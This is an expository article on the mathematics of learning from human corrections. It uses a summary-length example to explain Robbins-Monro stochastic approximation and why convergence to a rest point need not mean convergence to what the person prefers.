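# Does learning from human corrections converge to what the human prefers?

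## The correction loop and the claim that it converges

In learning from corrections, a person changes something a machine has produced, and the machine adjusts what it produces next. Many of the methods come from robotics. A robot follows a policy, the rule that turns its situation into an action, and a human teacher steps in when the action looks wrong. Welte and Rayyes (2025) describe the usual cycle in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*. Engineers train a first policy on recorded demonstrations, run it in the real world, and let the teacher correct errors as they happen. People also correct writing assistants without setting out to teach them, for example when they ask for a summary and rewrite it before sending it on. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) built a learner that uses such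 edits.

All such systems are built in the hope that the corrections will shrink and the outputs will end up where the person wants them. Some papers present this as a mathematical result and cite a theorem from *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951). The theorem is sound, but it concerns a sequence of noisy experiments, and applying it to a person's preferences requires assumptions about the person that the mathematics cannot establish.

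### One draft after another

Take an agent that drafts summaries for a single user, and ignore everything about a summary except its length. Write x(n) for the length of the n-th draft in words. The user edits the draft, and the *correction* c(n) is the edited length minus the drafted length. (More generally, a correction is the change a person makes or asks for in a proposal.) The agent then sets the length of its next draft by the rule

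x(n+1) = x(n) + a(n)c(n).

The *step size* a(n) is the fraction of the n-th correction that the agent adopts. At a step size of 1 the agent adopts the whole correction, and at 0 it ignores it.

This user wants about 300 words. That length is her *target*, written θ, which is the output she prefers. The definition leaves out her corrections because they can differ from what she prefers. For now, they match her target on average. The agent starts at 200 words, and her edited versions average 300 words, with a standard deviation of 30 because she does not count words and some documents need more room than others.

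Suppose the agent uses the step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the user edits the first three drafts to 320, 275 and 310 words. The first draft has 200 words, so the first correction is +120. The agent adopts all of it, and the second draft has 320 words. The second correction is −45. The agent adopts half of it, and the third draft has 297.5 words. The third correction is +12.5. The agent adopts a third of it, and the fourth draft has about 302 words. With these step sizes, each new draft's length is the average of all the edited lengths so far, so the poor starting point of 200 words no longer affects the drafts after the first edit.

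The *expected correction*, h(x), is the average correction that a policy setting x would receive. Nobody observes it directly, only the individual corrections. In the example, h(x) = 300 − x, so a 200-word draft would gain 100 words on average and a 340-word draft would lose 40. A *rest point* is a policy setting at which the expected correction is zero. The only one here is 300 words. People still edit individual drafts of that length, but they lengthen some and shorten others by similar amounts.

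Real policies have more than one setting, and people want different things in different situations. The simulated user in Gao and colleagues' work prefers bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer style for movie reviews. *Preference matching* therefore means that the agent's output in each context is the one the person prefers there. With one kind of document and one setting, this means drafts of 300 words. If the same user wanted 300 words for reports and 100 for emails, an agent with a single length setting could not match both preferences, even if that setting converged steadily.

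### What a person can send back

A full edit is the most informative signal because it gives both a direction and a distance. Robotics researchers call it an absolute correction. The teacher takes over and performs the action, and in the notation of *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2025), that action becomes the training label. In the summary example, the c(n) in the update is the whole difference between the edited and drafted lengths.

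Often the person gives only a direction. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, trained driving policies and a robot arm this way. For each dimension of an action, the teacher sends +1, −1 or 0, and the program multiplies that signal by a magnitude the engineers chose beforehand. Li and colleagues note that such relative corrections require less effort from the teacher than full demonstrations do. The user of the summary agent would click "longer" or "shorter". With a preset magnitude of 20 words, "longer" counts as +20 in the update whether the draft has 200 words or 290.

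The switch from edits to clicks also changes where the drafts can settle. The expected correction now depends on how often she clicks each button, and it is zero at the length where "longer" and "shorter" are equally common. Robbins and Monro treated essentially this case in 1951, with an experimenter who sets a level and learns only whether a hidden random quantity lies below it. They showed that their update finds any chosen quantile of that quantity, which for evenly weighted clicks is the median. So clicks lead towards the median of the lengths the user would have wanted on different days, while full edits lead towards the mean. The two are the same if her scatter around 300 is symmetric, but the mean is higher for someone who usually wants 280 words and occasionally wants 500.

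Overrides and approvals contain even less information. An override of a 200-word draft doesn't show whether the draft was too long or too short. *NPO* (Gaikwad and Doke, 2025) describes a system that recommends repairs in data-centre networks and keeps a score R between 0 and 1 for each recommendation. After each response, the system updates the score by the rule R ← R + η(y − R), where y is 1 for a "like", 0 for an override and 0.5 for a neutral response. This has the same form as the update for draft lengths, with η as the step size and y − R in place of the correction, and *NPO* cites Robbins and Monro for its convergence. But the rule changes only the score. If the user approves 200-word drafts three times in ten, the score of a 200-word draft can settle at 0.3 while the draft stays at 200 words. Another part of the system has to use the scores to change what it proposes.

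Finally, the person may grade the output. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), an interface for collecting several kinds of human feedback, groups numeric scores with yes-or-no judgments as evaluative feedback. Six out of ten for a 200-word summary has no sign and no unit of length, so the agent cannot add it to x(n) and has to compare grades instead. A procedure that Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published in 1952 tries two neighbouring settings and steps according to the difference in their grades. If 190 words earn a 5 and 210 words a 6, the estimated slope is +0.05 points per word, and the agent uses this slope in place of the correction. The rest point is then a length at which her average grade stops changing, which may be the top of the curve or just a flat stretch of it.

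A user may also make no correction. Gao and colleagues treat an unedited response as an edit that returns the same text, and Pérez-Dattari and colleagues skip the update when the teacher gives no advice. In both cases the policy receives a correction of zero, whether the person was satisfied or too busy to respond.

### Finding a zero through noise

Stochastic approximation is a family of methods for finding where an unknown function crosses zero when each measurement returns the function's value plus a random error. In the notation of *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026), the task is to find the root of h(x) = E[H(x, ξ)], where E denotes the average over the random influence ξ and the learner sees only the noisy values H(x, ξ). Yu, Banerjee and Ritov (2025), in *The Root Finding Problem Revisited*, use dose-finding in medicine as a motivating example.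 Researchers want the dose at which a certain share of patients shows a toxic reaction. They cannot see the curve that links dose to risk, but they can give one patient one dose and observe the result.

Robbins and Monro treat the general problem of finding the level x at which an experiment's expected response M(x) equals a chosen value α. After each observed response y(n), the experimenter changes the level by a(n)(α − y(n)), which lowers it if the response was above α and raises it if the response was below. The summary agent's update rule is the same, with draft length as the level and the correction as α − y(n).

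The match is algebraically exact. Any correction equals h(x), the expected correction at the current setting, plus a remainder, and the remainder averages zero because h(x) is defined as the average. The algebra doesn't establish that errors relative to what the user prefers also average zero, which is a substantive assumption and can be false.

Because corrections are noisy, the agent cannot use methods that rely on observing the function directly. At 290 words the expected correction is +10, but with normally distributed noise and a standard deviation of 30, about 37 per cent of corrections at that length point the wrong way. An agent that kept reacting in full to each correction would never settle. The *Robbins-Monro step-size conditions* therefore require the step sizes to sum to infinity and their squares to sum to a finite number. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)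 explains that the infinite sum lets the agent travel any distance to the solution, while the finite sum of squares keeps the accumulated noise finite.

The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... satisfies both conditions. A constant step of 0.1 violates the condition on the squares, so the summary agent's drafts would keep varying around 300 words, with a standard deviation of about 7. Steps of 1, 1/4, 1/9, ... shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and half of the first edit's error would stay in the drafts permanently. If that edit came out at 330 words, later drafts would centre on 315. Both failures appear in the economics survey's own numerical test, where the error levelled off at 0.17 with a constant step of 0.05 and stalled at 4.03 with steps of 1/n².

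The engineer chooses the step sizes, but the remaining assumptions concern the person. *Stationarity* means that the distribution of corrections depends only on the present proposal, not on the date or on earlier proposals. A 250-word draft must get the same distribution of edits in the first week as in the fortieth, whether the drafts before it were long or short. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences can evolve with time, which would violate this assumption.

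*Consistency* means that the person's corrections all derive from one target. Statisticians use the word for a procedure that converges to the right answer, but here it describes the person. Its mathematical form is the *pointing condition*, which requires the expected correction h(x) to have a positive component towards the target from every other setting. With several dials, h(x) need not point straight at the target. With one dial, the condition is (θ − x)h(x) > 0, so drafts shorter than the 300-word target gain length on average and longer drafts lose it. Yu and colleagues state the same requirement with the sign reversed, for a function that is negative below its root and positive above.

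### The claim in three steps

"The agent converges to what the user prefers" bundles together three statements:

1. The proposals settle, so that the draft length approaches some fixed number.
2. They settle at a rest point, where the expected correction is zero.
3. The rest point is what the person prefers.

Under assumptions about the step sizes, the noise and the shape of h, the Robbins-Monro theorem shows that the correction loop settles at a rest point. It does not show that this point is what the human prefers. Robbins and Monro use θ for the solution of M(x) = α, which the responses themselves determine. When a paper on human feedback applies their theorem and uses θ for the user's preference, it assumes through its notation that the rest point is what the user prefers.

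A small change to the example separates the two meanings. Suppose the user's word counter includes a heading and a source line that together take up 30 words. She wants 300 words of summary, but she edits until the counter shows about 300, which leaves about 270 words of text. Her corrections are stationary and push every draft towards a single length, so the theorem applies and the drafts converge to 270 words. But her average edit shortens drafts of between 270 and 300 words, which are already too short, so the pointing condition holds for 270 and fails for her target of 300. Anyone who assumes the pointing condition for the target has already assumed that the rest point is the preferred one, so the proof can't establish that it is.

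Several research groups decline to make this assumption about real corrections. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change that turns a trajectory (a stretch of behaviour) into one the person likes better, so the result only has to be an improvement. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) worked with 876 corrections from 120 people. They say the corrected motion may be an acceptable recovery from where the robot had got to, and need not be what the person would have wanted overall. Li and colleagues call it over-optimistic to treat the actions implied by directional corrections as optimal. They instead treat each correction as marking out a set of acceptable actions, which further corrections narrow down.

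Gao and colleagues explicitly assume that a hidden preference drives all of the user's edits, and that the output of an agent that inferred this preference would need the fewest edits. In their experiments, GPT-4 plays the user and edits towards a preference that the researchers wrote for it, so the link between edits and preference holds largely by construction. They concede in a footnote that in practice people may make edits inconsistent with their own preference.

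More corrections would not settle this, because a user who wants 300 words and misreads her counter can make exactly the same edits as a user who wants 270 and reads hers correctly. To tell them apart, an agent needs either evidence other than the edits, such as the answer to a direct question about the finished text, or a model of how the user produces her edits. Wang and Fitzgerald faced a similar difficulty when testing their method. Nobody can directly observe how a person values a robot's behaviour, so they checked whether they could use the learned values to identify the person's goal and predict the person's corrections.

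## The Robbins-Monro theorem, condition by condition

### The result of 1951

Robbins and Monro proved that under certain conditions the experimenter's level x(n) approaches θ, the level at which the expected response M(x) equals α. For the summary agent, α − M(x) is the expected correction h(x).

Robbins and Monro first require every response, at every level, to lie between −C and C for a single constant C. The curve M must also lie below α to the left of θ and above α to the right, which is the pointing condition for a policy with one dial. Their proof needs slightly more than this, and the theorem has two versions with different additional conditions. In one, M stays at least some fixed distance from α on both sides of θ, so it jumps at θ. A user who counts every word and never clicks the wrong button produces such a jump at 300 words. In the other, M never decreases, equals α at θ and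 has a positive slope there. This version suits a user who makes more mistakes the closer a draft is to 300 words.

Robbins and Monro require the squares of the step sizes to have a finite sum, as modern versions of the theorem do. They also require that the ratios of each step size to the sum of all earlier ones add up to infinity. They use this second condition because the responses are bounded, so the pull towards θ may be no stronger far from θ than near it, while by the n-th trial the level can have strayed as far as the sum of the earlier steps allows. Dividing by that sum compares each step with the distance it may have to help cover. By the Abel-Dini theorem, a classical result on series, this condition is equivalent to the modern one that the step sizes sum to infinity.

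Under these conditions, the average of (x(n) − θ)² over all possible histories up to trial n tends to zero as n grows. Statisticians call this convergence in mean square. It implies that for any fixed margin, such as five words, the probability that the n-th draft misses the target by more than that margin also tends to zero.

Robbins and Monro called their restrictions "severe", and full edits violate the one that bounds responses. A user who wants 300 words would cut 700 from a draft of 1,000 words and 9,700 from a draft of 10,000, so no constant C covers every draft length. However, if she never returns more than 2,000 words and no step size exceeds 1, drafts that start below 2,000 words stay below it, and the corrections that actually occur are bounded. But normally distributed scatter has no upper limit, so the 1951 theorem strictly does not apply to edits that vary in that way.

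### Quantiles from yes-or-no responses

Robbins and Monro worked through only one application in detail, and it resembles the case of "longer" and "shorter" clicks. Each trial has a hidden threshold z(n), drawn independently from an unknown distribution, where F(x) is the probability that a threshold is at most x. The experimenter wants to find the level θ at which F(θ) = α. Robbins and Monro credit the idea of finding θ by a convergent sequence of trials to a 1946 naval ordnance report by T. W. Anderson, P. J. McCarthy and J. W. Tukey.

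We can verify most of the conditions without knowing F. The response is 1 if the threshold is at or below the level and 0 otherwise, so it is bounded. Its expected value at level x is F(x), so the unknown curve M is the distribution function F, which never decreases. We still have to assume that F reaches α at θ with a positive slope, which means that thresholds occur near θ. This assumption fails if, for example, a user wants 200 words on half of her days and 400 on the others. F is then flat between 200 and 400, so every length in between is a median and the theorem has no single point for the drafts to approach.

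For the summary agent, z(n) is the length the user has in mind on a given day, and weighting the clicks evenly corresponds to α = 1/2. If the designer chose α = 0.9 instead, a "longer" click would move the next draft nine times as far as a "shorter" click. The drafts would then converge to the length that is enough on nine days out of ten, which is about 338 words if the lengths the user wants are normally distributed with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 30. Both agents satisfy every condition and converge, but the same user, clicking in the same way, gets summaries of different lengths because the designers chose different values of α.

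Bounded responses also limit how much each click can change the draft's length. Suppose the first click changes it by 20 words, the second by 10, the third by 6.7 and so on. Starting from 200 words, the agent needs at least 83 clicks to reach 300, even if she clicks "longer" every time. With full edits and steps of 1/n, the first edit brings the draft close to 300.

### What Blum and Dvoretzky added

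Mean-square convergence describes an average over many possible histories, but each user experiences only one. Suppose an agent's n-th draft is 100 words off with probability 1/n, independently of the other drafts, and otherwise exactly right. Its mean squared error is 10,000/n, which tends to zero. But the probabilities 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... sum to infinity, and a standard result in probability theory shows that the user will then see infinitely many bad drafts. Convergence *with probability 1*, also called almost sure convergence, rules this out because it means that the sequence of drafts the user sees will settle at the limit.

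Blum (1954), in *Approximation Methods which Converge with Probability one*, proved this stronger conclusion under weaker conditions. The introduction to *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* (Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun, 2022) describes the changes. Wolfowitz had already replaced bounded responses with bounded variance, but he still needed a bounded curve M and obtained only convergence in probability. Blum kept the bounded variance and let M grow as fast as a straight line, so that |M(x)| ≤ A|x| + B for some constants A and B. Full edits now meet the conditions, because 300 − x is a straight line and the variance is 900 at every length. Blum's second 1954 paper, *Multidimensional Stochastic Approximation Methods*, gave conditions for almost sure convergence when there are several unknowns, as there are in a policy with several dials.

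In *On Stochastic Approximation*, Dvoretzky (1956) took a more general view, treating the random part as noise added to a scheme that would converge without it. Each new value is T + Y, where T may depend on all the earlier values and Y is noise whose average, given those values, is zero. Roughly, T must bring the value closer to θ by amounts that sum to infinity, apart from disturbances that die out, and the variances of the noise must have a finite sum. Dvoretzky showed that the values then converge to θ in mean square and with probability 1, and derived the convergence of the Robbins-Monro procedure as a special case under the same conditions as Blum.

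One of Dvoretzky's extensions allows the noise to be biased, provided the biases, each multiplied by its step size, have a finite sum. With steps of 1/n, a permanent bias of 30 words gives the sum 30 + 15 + 10 + ..., which is infinite, so the extension does not cover a user who always misreads her word counter by 30 words. If she instead misreads it by 30/n words at the n-th edit, the sum is 30(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...), or about 49, and the drafts still converge to her target.

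Dvoretzky also explained why M needs the straight-line limit. His example has steps of 1/n, no noise, and a correction towards the target equal to the square of the error. In the summary example, a 303-word draft would receive a correction of −9, which the agent would adopt in full, writing 294 words. The next correction would be +36, and the agent would adopt half of it, writing 312. The next two drafts would have 264 and 588 words, and the one after that would need a negative length. Every correction points towards 300, but the errors grow without bound because the corrections grow faster than the steps shrink. Dvoretzky thought this would cause no trouble in practice, where one usually knows a finite range that contains the answer and can replace responses outside it with fixed ones. Capping the agent's drafts at 1,000 words is a cruder version of the same safeguard.

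Few results in this field have been checked more closely than this one. Vajjha and colleagues proved Dvoretzky's theorem for a single unknown in Coq, a program that verifies each logical step. So when a claim of convergence to someone's preferences is wrong, it is probably because the person doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

### The theorem in its modern form

Let the agent update by x(n+1) = x(n) + a(n)c(n), and let "the past" mean everything up to and including the n-th draft, but not the user's response to it. The theorem assumes the following:

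- The expected correction h(x) is a continuous function of x alone, and (θ − x)h(x) > 0 for every x other than θ.
- Given the past, the n-th correction has the average h(x(n)). In other words, the noise c(n) − h(x(n)) has conditional mean zero.
- For some constant K, the average of c(n)² given the past is at most K(1 + (x(n) − θ)²).
- The step sizes a(n) are positive, their sum is infinite, and the sum of their squares is finite.

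Then x(n) converges to θ with probability 1 from any starting point. With several dials, (θ − x)h(x) becomes an inner product and the squares become squared lengths, but nothing else changes.

*Stochastic Optimization for Numerical Evaluation of Imprecise Probabilities* (Syring and Martin, 2021) states nearly the same theorem without requiring h to be continuous. Without continuity, the agent can converge to the wrong length. Suppose a user extends any draft under 250 words to exactly 250, because her editor enforces that minimum, and brings every draft of 250 words or more to 300. Her corrections have no noise, and they point towards 300 from every other length. An agent that starts at 200 words with steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... then writes drafts of 225, 233 and 237.5 words. Its drafts approach 250 words but never reach it, so it never sees the edits that would take it to 300. Continuity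 excludes such cases, because a continuous expected correction that is positive between 200 and 299 words cannot come arbitrarily close to zero in that range. Dvoretzky instead assumed that the expected correction is bounded away from zero on every interval that is some distance from θ. His condition also admits the careful clicker, whose expected correction jumps at the target.

The theorem's noise assumption requires corrections to 290-word drafts to have expected value h(290) on each occasion, whatever came before. This is stronger than the definition of h, which only makes them average h(290) across all the occasions when such drafts appear. Suppose the user edits to 290 words in busy weeks and to 310 in quiet ones. After a few short edits, the next is likely to be short as well, so the noise no longer has conditional mean zero. The drafts may still converge, but proving it would require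 a different theorem. With steps of 1/n, they are the running mean of her edited lengths, which approaches 300 if busy and quiet weeks balance out.

The third assumption limits how widely the corrections may vary, and it cannot be dropped either. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, construct a process that never settles even though its step sizes meet both conditions. In terms of edits, suppose the user returns 299 words almost every time, but at the n-th edit, with probability 1/n, she returns n words more than that. Her edited lengths average 300 at every n, so the pointing condition holds and the noise has mean zero, but the variance of her edits grows with n. With steps of n^(−3/4), which satisfy both step-size conditions, a large edit at n = 10,000 lengthens the next draft by about 10 words, and one at n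 = 100 million by about 100. Large edits become rarer but never stop, and the jumps they cause in the drafts grow without limit.

### The proof, through the squared distance

Syring and Martin's proof follows one quantity, the squared distance D(n) = (x(n) − θ)². Inserting the update rule gives

D(n+1) = D(n) − 2a(n)(θ − x(n))c(n) + a(n)²c(n)².

Now average over the n-th correction, given the past. Because the noise has conditional mean zero, c(n) in the middle term becomes h(x(n)). The third assumption limits the average of c(n)² in the last term to K(1 + D(n)). Together these give

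E[D(n+1) | past] ≤ (1 + Ka(n)²)D(n) + Ka(n)² − 2a(n)(θ − x(n))h(x(n)).

The final term is the agent's expected progress, and the pointing condition ensures that it never has the wrong sign. The terms with Ka(n)² are the error added by acting on noisy corrections.

In the summary example, the average of c(n)² is D(n) + 900. A draft of 200 words has D = 10,000. With a step of 0.1, the expected progress subtracts 2,000 from the squared distance and the squared-step term adds 109, so the expected squared distance falls to 8,109. At 297 words, D is 9. The same step now subtracts 1.8 and adds 9.1, which raises the expected squared distance to about 16. Because progress is proportional to the step and the added term is proportional to its square, a small enough step reduces the expected squared distance at any length other than 300. At 297 words, the step has to be below 0.02.

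Joseph Doob had shown that a non-negative quantity converges if its expected next value never exceeds its present value. Such a quantity is called a supermartingale. D(n) does not quite qualify, since noise can raise its expected value when the draft is already close to 300. Herbert Robbins returned to the subject in 1971 with David Siegmund, and together they proved a theorem on "almost supermartingales" that covers this case. Liu and colleagues restate it for a non-negative quantity z(n) that satisfies

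E[z(n+1) | past] ≤ (1 + β(n))z(n) + ξ(n) − ζ(n),

where β(n), ξ(n) and ζ(n) are also non-negative and depend only on the past. If the β(n) have a finite sum and the ξ(n) have a finite sum, then with probability 1 z(n) converges to a finite limit, and the ζ(n) have a finite sum too. A household budget gives the intuition. If someone's total income is finite and her balance can never fall below zero, her total spending must be finite as well.

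To apply the theorem, let z(n) be the squared distance D(n), let β(n) and ξ(n) both be Ka(n)², and let ζ(n) be the progress term 2a(n)(θ − x(n))h(x(n)). The sums of β(n) and ξ(n) are finite because the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum. The pointing condition makes ζ(n) non-negative. The theorem then implies that D(n) converges, so the drafts' distance from 300 words settles at some fixed value.

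The proof now uses the infinite sum of the steps for the first time, to show that this distance is zero. Suppose the drafts settled 10 words from the target. From some point on, every draft would be between 5 and 15 words off. With h(x) = 300 − x, the product (θ − x)h(x) would be at least 25 for each of them, and the progress term would be at least 50a(n). Since the steps sum to infinity, the progress terms would too. But by Robbins and Siegmund's theorem their sum is finite, so the drafts cannot settle 10 words away. The same argument rules out every distance except zero, and it works for any continuous h that satisfies the pointing condition.

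Robbins and Monro tracked the same squared distance in 1951, but they averaged it over all histories, so their conclusion is about averages. Conditioning on the past at each step gives a conclusion about the single run that a user experiences. The user cannot tell from either argument how long she will have to wait. Neri and Powell (2024), in *A Quantitative Robbins-Siegmund Theorem*, point out that convergence under the 1971 theorem can be arbitrarily slow without further assumptions about the progress term.

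### What each step-size condition does

Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... produce a running mean. It converges by the strong law of large numbers, under which the average of independent samples from one distribution approaches the true mean. The typical error after n edits is 30/√n words, or 10 words after 9 edits and 3 words after 100.

These steps are also close to the best available. Dvoretzky worked out which step sizes give the smallest guaranteed mean squared error, given the strength of the pull, the noise in the responses and the largest possible error in the first guess. For an agent that starts at most 100 words away and receives responses that scatter by 30 words, his formula gives 1/(n + 0.09). The agent adopts about 92 per cent of the first correction instead of all of it, because its first guess contains some information. After that, the two sequences of steps are almost the same.

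Suppose the steps shrink too fast, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each full edit would on average close the whole gap, so the agent keeps half of its initial error after the first edit, three quarters of that after the second, and seven eighths of that after the third. The product 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × ... converges to about 0.289 rather than zero, so about 29 per cent of the initial error remains permanently. An agent that starts at 200 words ends up, on average, at 271. The noise also has a permanent effect, because the first few edits have large weights that later edits can't dilute, and the final lengths of different runs have a standard deviation of about 11 words. Successive drafts hardly differ, so the agent looks to the user as if it has converged, but she keeps adding about 29 words to each draft.

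The effect is starker with clicks. If each click counts as a 20-word change, and the agent multiplies successive changes by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, all the user's clicks together can change the draft length by at most 20 words. Drafts that start at 200 words therefore never get past 220.

A constant step a eventually removes the initial error completely, but the drafts keep varying. To find by how much, write V for the long-run variance of the draft length around 300 and σ² for the variance of the edits, which is 900 here. Each update shrinks the existing deviation by the factor 1 − a and adds a fresh error of a times the noise. In the long run the variance before and after an update must be equal, so

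V = (1 − a)²V + a²σ², which gives V = aσ²/(2 − a).

At a = 0.1 the variance is 47.4 and the standard deviation is 6.9 words. The standard deviation rises to 17 words at a = 0.5 and to the full 30 words at a = 1, where the agent copies the length of the last edit. Reducing the step to 0.01 lowers the standard deviation to about 2 words, but the agent then needs roughly ten times as many edits to recover from a bad starting value. More corrections do not reduce this variation, but a designer may accept it if she expects the user's preferences to change.

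Some steps between these extremes shrink too slowly to meet the condition on the squares. For example, the squares of 1, 1/√2, 1/√3, ... are 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., which sum to infinity, so the theorem above does not cover these steps. The summary agent's drafts still converge with them. *Almost Sure Convergence of Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains why for steps proportional to 1/n^ξ, assuming that the pull grows at least in proportion to the distance from the target, as it does with full edits. How slowly the steps can shrink depends on how often the noise takes extreme values. If the p-th power of the noise's size has a finite average, every exponent ξ above 1/p and up to 1 gives convergence with probability 1. The paper also shows, by constructing an example, that convergence can fail when ξ is 1/p or less.

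Finite variance is the case p = 2, which requires ξ to be above 1/2. For steps of this form, that is the classical condition that the squared steps have a finite sum. If the noise is normally distributed, every power of it has a finite average, and any ξ above zero will do. If the user's edits had such heavy tails that only powers up to 1.5 had a finite average, ξ would have to exceed 2/3. So the condition on the squares is right when we know only that the variance is finite, but stricter than necessary when higher powers also have finite averages. Convergence in mean square does not need it, provided the steps shrink to zero and sum to infinity. With steps of 1/√n instead of 1/n, the typical error after 100 edits is about 7 words instead of 3.

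### Which conditions the designer controls

Anyone can check the step-size conditions on paper before the system has users, but choosing good step sizes doesn't make the other conditions true. The designer can influence the user's responses somewhat, for instance by capping draft lengths to prevent enormous corrections.

A user can prevent convergence even when the designer's step sizes satisfy both conditions. Steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... satisfy them, but the user may gradually lose interest. Her first correction covers half of the gap between the draft and her target of 300 words, her second a third, and her third a quarter. Every correction still points towards her target. But the agent adopts only half of the first correction, a third of the second and a quarter of the third, so it closes 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 of the remaining gap. These fractions have a finite sum, and half of the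 initial error never goes away, so an agent that starts at 200 words settles at around 250. The movement towards the target has to sum to infinity, as in Dvoretzky's version of the theorem, and this movement depends on the user's effort as well as on the step size. The modern statement excludes this case by requiring h to depend only on the draft, not on when the user corrects it.

The table sorts the conditions accordingly.

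| Condition | What it does in the proof | What it means for the summary agent | Who or what determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step sizes sum to infinity | Excludes every limiting distance except zero | The agent can make up any initial error | The designer |
| Squared step sizes have a finite sum | Makes the squared distance converge | Single edits matter less and less | The designer |
| Pointing condition | Keeps the progress term from turning negative | Drafts under 300 words gain length on average, and longer ones lose it | Claim about the person |
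| Continuous expected correction | Keeps progress from fading before the target | She has no threshold, such as a 250-word minimum, at which the drafts can stall | Claim about the person |
| Expected correction depends only on the present draft | Lets one function h describe every round | She edits a 250-word draft as thoroughly in week forty as in week one | Claim about the person |
| Noise has conditional mean zero | Replaces c(n) with h(x(n)) in the progress term | Her recent edits do not reveal whether the next will run long or short | Claim about the person |
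| Bounded growth of squared corrections | Limits the price of acting on noisy corrections | Her edits do not become wilder over time or out of proportion to the error | Claim about the person |

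## Corrections that do not point to one target

A user can meet every condition in the table except the pointing condition. The squared-distance proof then fails, because the progress term may be zero or negative. Mathematicians use a different method to work out where the drafts can go in this case.

### From noisy edits to a differential equation

The differential-equation method replaces the noisy sequence of drafts with a smooth path. Lennart Ljung introduced it in 1977, and Harold Kushner and Dean Clark developed it in a book the following year. *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (Benaïm, 1999) surveys the general theory that grew out of their work.

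Imagine a clock that each correction advances by its step size. With steps of 1/n, it reads about 5.2 after 100 edits and 14.4 after a million. Late in the run, one unit of clock time contains many corrections, and each changes the draft so little that the expected correction stays almost the same from one edit to the next. Meanwhile the noise cancels. Edits 10 to 27 take up about one unit, and their noise typically shifts the draft by about 8 words. Edits 1,000 to 2,718 also take up one unit, but their noise shifts it by less than one word. What remains is steady movement at the rate of the expected correction:

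dx/dt = h(x).

For the user whose edits average 300 words, h(x) = 300 − x, and the path closes about 63 per cent of the remaining gap to 300 in each unit of clock time. Because the step sizes sum to infinity, clock time grows without limit, so the drafts can go wherever the equation leads.

*Stochastic approximation in non-markovian environments revisited* (Borkar, 2026) states a theorem that keeps the earlier theorem's conditions on the step sizes and the noise but drops the pointing condition. It also requires the expected correction to be Lipschitz, which means that the correction changes at most in proportion to a change in the draft. Under these conditions, the drafts approach an *internally chain transitive invariant set* of the differential equation with probability 1, a conclusion Borkar credits to Benaïm. "Invariant" means that a path through any point of the set stays in the set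 for all time, past and future. "Chain transitive" means that one can get from any point of the set to any other by following the equation for long stretches and making arbitrarily small jumps in between.

A single rest point and a closed loop are both such sets. If the pointing condition holds, the distance to the target shrinks along every path, and the target is the only bounded set that qualifies. Without that condition, the theorem guarantees nothing about how good the limit is. *The trace-reinforced ants process does not find shortest paths* (2021) applies the same theory to a learning process that misses the best answer.

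The drafts must also stay within a finite range, a condition missing from Borkar's list. The designer of the summary agent can ensure this by capping the length. *Stabilization of stochastic approximation by step size adaptation* (2010) covers corrections that grow exponentially with the error. In its method, the learner scales down the step wherever corrections can be very large, and the paper proves that the learner has to do this only finitely many times.

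### Three rest points and one target

Introductory accounts often assume that the expected correction is zero at only one setting. *Stochastic Approximation Algorithms (Including Stochastic Gradient Descent)* (2007) does so openly, "for simplicity". But suppose the user still prefers 300 words and edits locally, tidying the draft in front of her instead of writing the summary she wants. A draft of fewer than 220 words covers little beyond the main finding, so she turns it into a neat 150-word abstract. A longer draft already has the outline of a full summary, and she brings it towards 300 words. For drafts between 100 and 350 words, let

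h(x) = −(x − 150)(x − 220)(x − 300)/10,000,

and let the corrections stop growing outside that range. The rest points are 150, 220 and 300. A 200-word draft loses 10 words on average, although she would like it to have 100 more. A 260-word draft gains about 18.

The differential equation leads to 150 words from every starting length below 220, including 200. These lengths make up the *basin of attraction* of the 150-word rest point. The actual agent may leave this basin early on, while its steps are large. With a first step of 1 and edits that scatter by 30 words, its second draft has 190 words on average and exceeds 220 about 16 per cent of the time. Two agents with the same user and the same first draft can therefore settle at different lengths. Robin Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* includes the general result that an agent has a positive probability of ending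 at a stable rest point if it can still reach the neighbourhood of that point. "Stable" means only that nearby corrections lead back to the point, whether or not the user likes the result.

The 220-word rest point is unstable, because shorter drafts get shorter and longer ones get longer. Without noise, an agent that started at exactly 220 words would stay there. Pemantle (1990), in *Nonconvergence to Unstable Points in Urn Models and Stochastic Approximations*, proved that agents with steps of order 1/n cannot converge to such a point if the noise is "sufficiently omnidirectional". Noise that keeps pushing both ways is enough when the agent adjusts only one setting, such as length. If it also adjusts technical detail, noise in length alone might not move it away from an unstable level of detail.

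In the proof for one dial, the noise still to come after n edits can carry the draft a distance proportional to 1/√n from the rest point. At that distance, the expected correction points away from the rest point and is strong enough to give the draft a fixed chance of never returning. Since this chance does not shrink as n grows, the probability that the draft stays near the rest point for ever is zero. Pemantle's survey illustrates the result with an urn of red and black balls. Someone draws three balls with replacement, adds a ball of the majority colour, and repeats. An even mixture is a rest point, but the share of red balls tends to 0 or 1 with probability 1.

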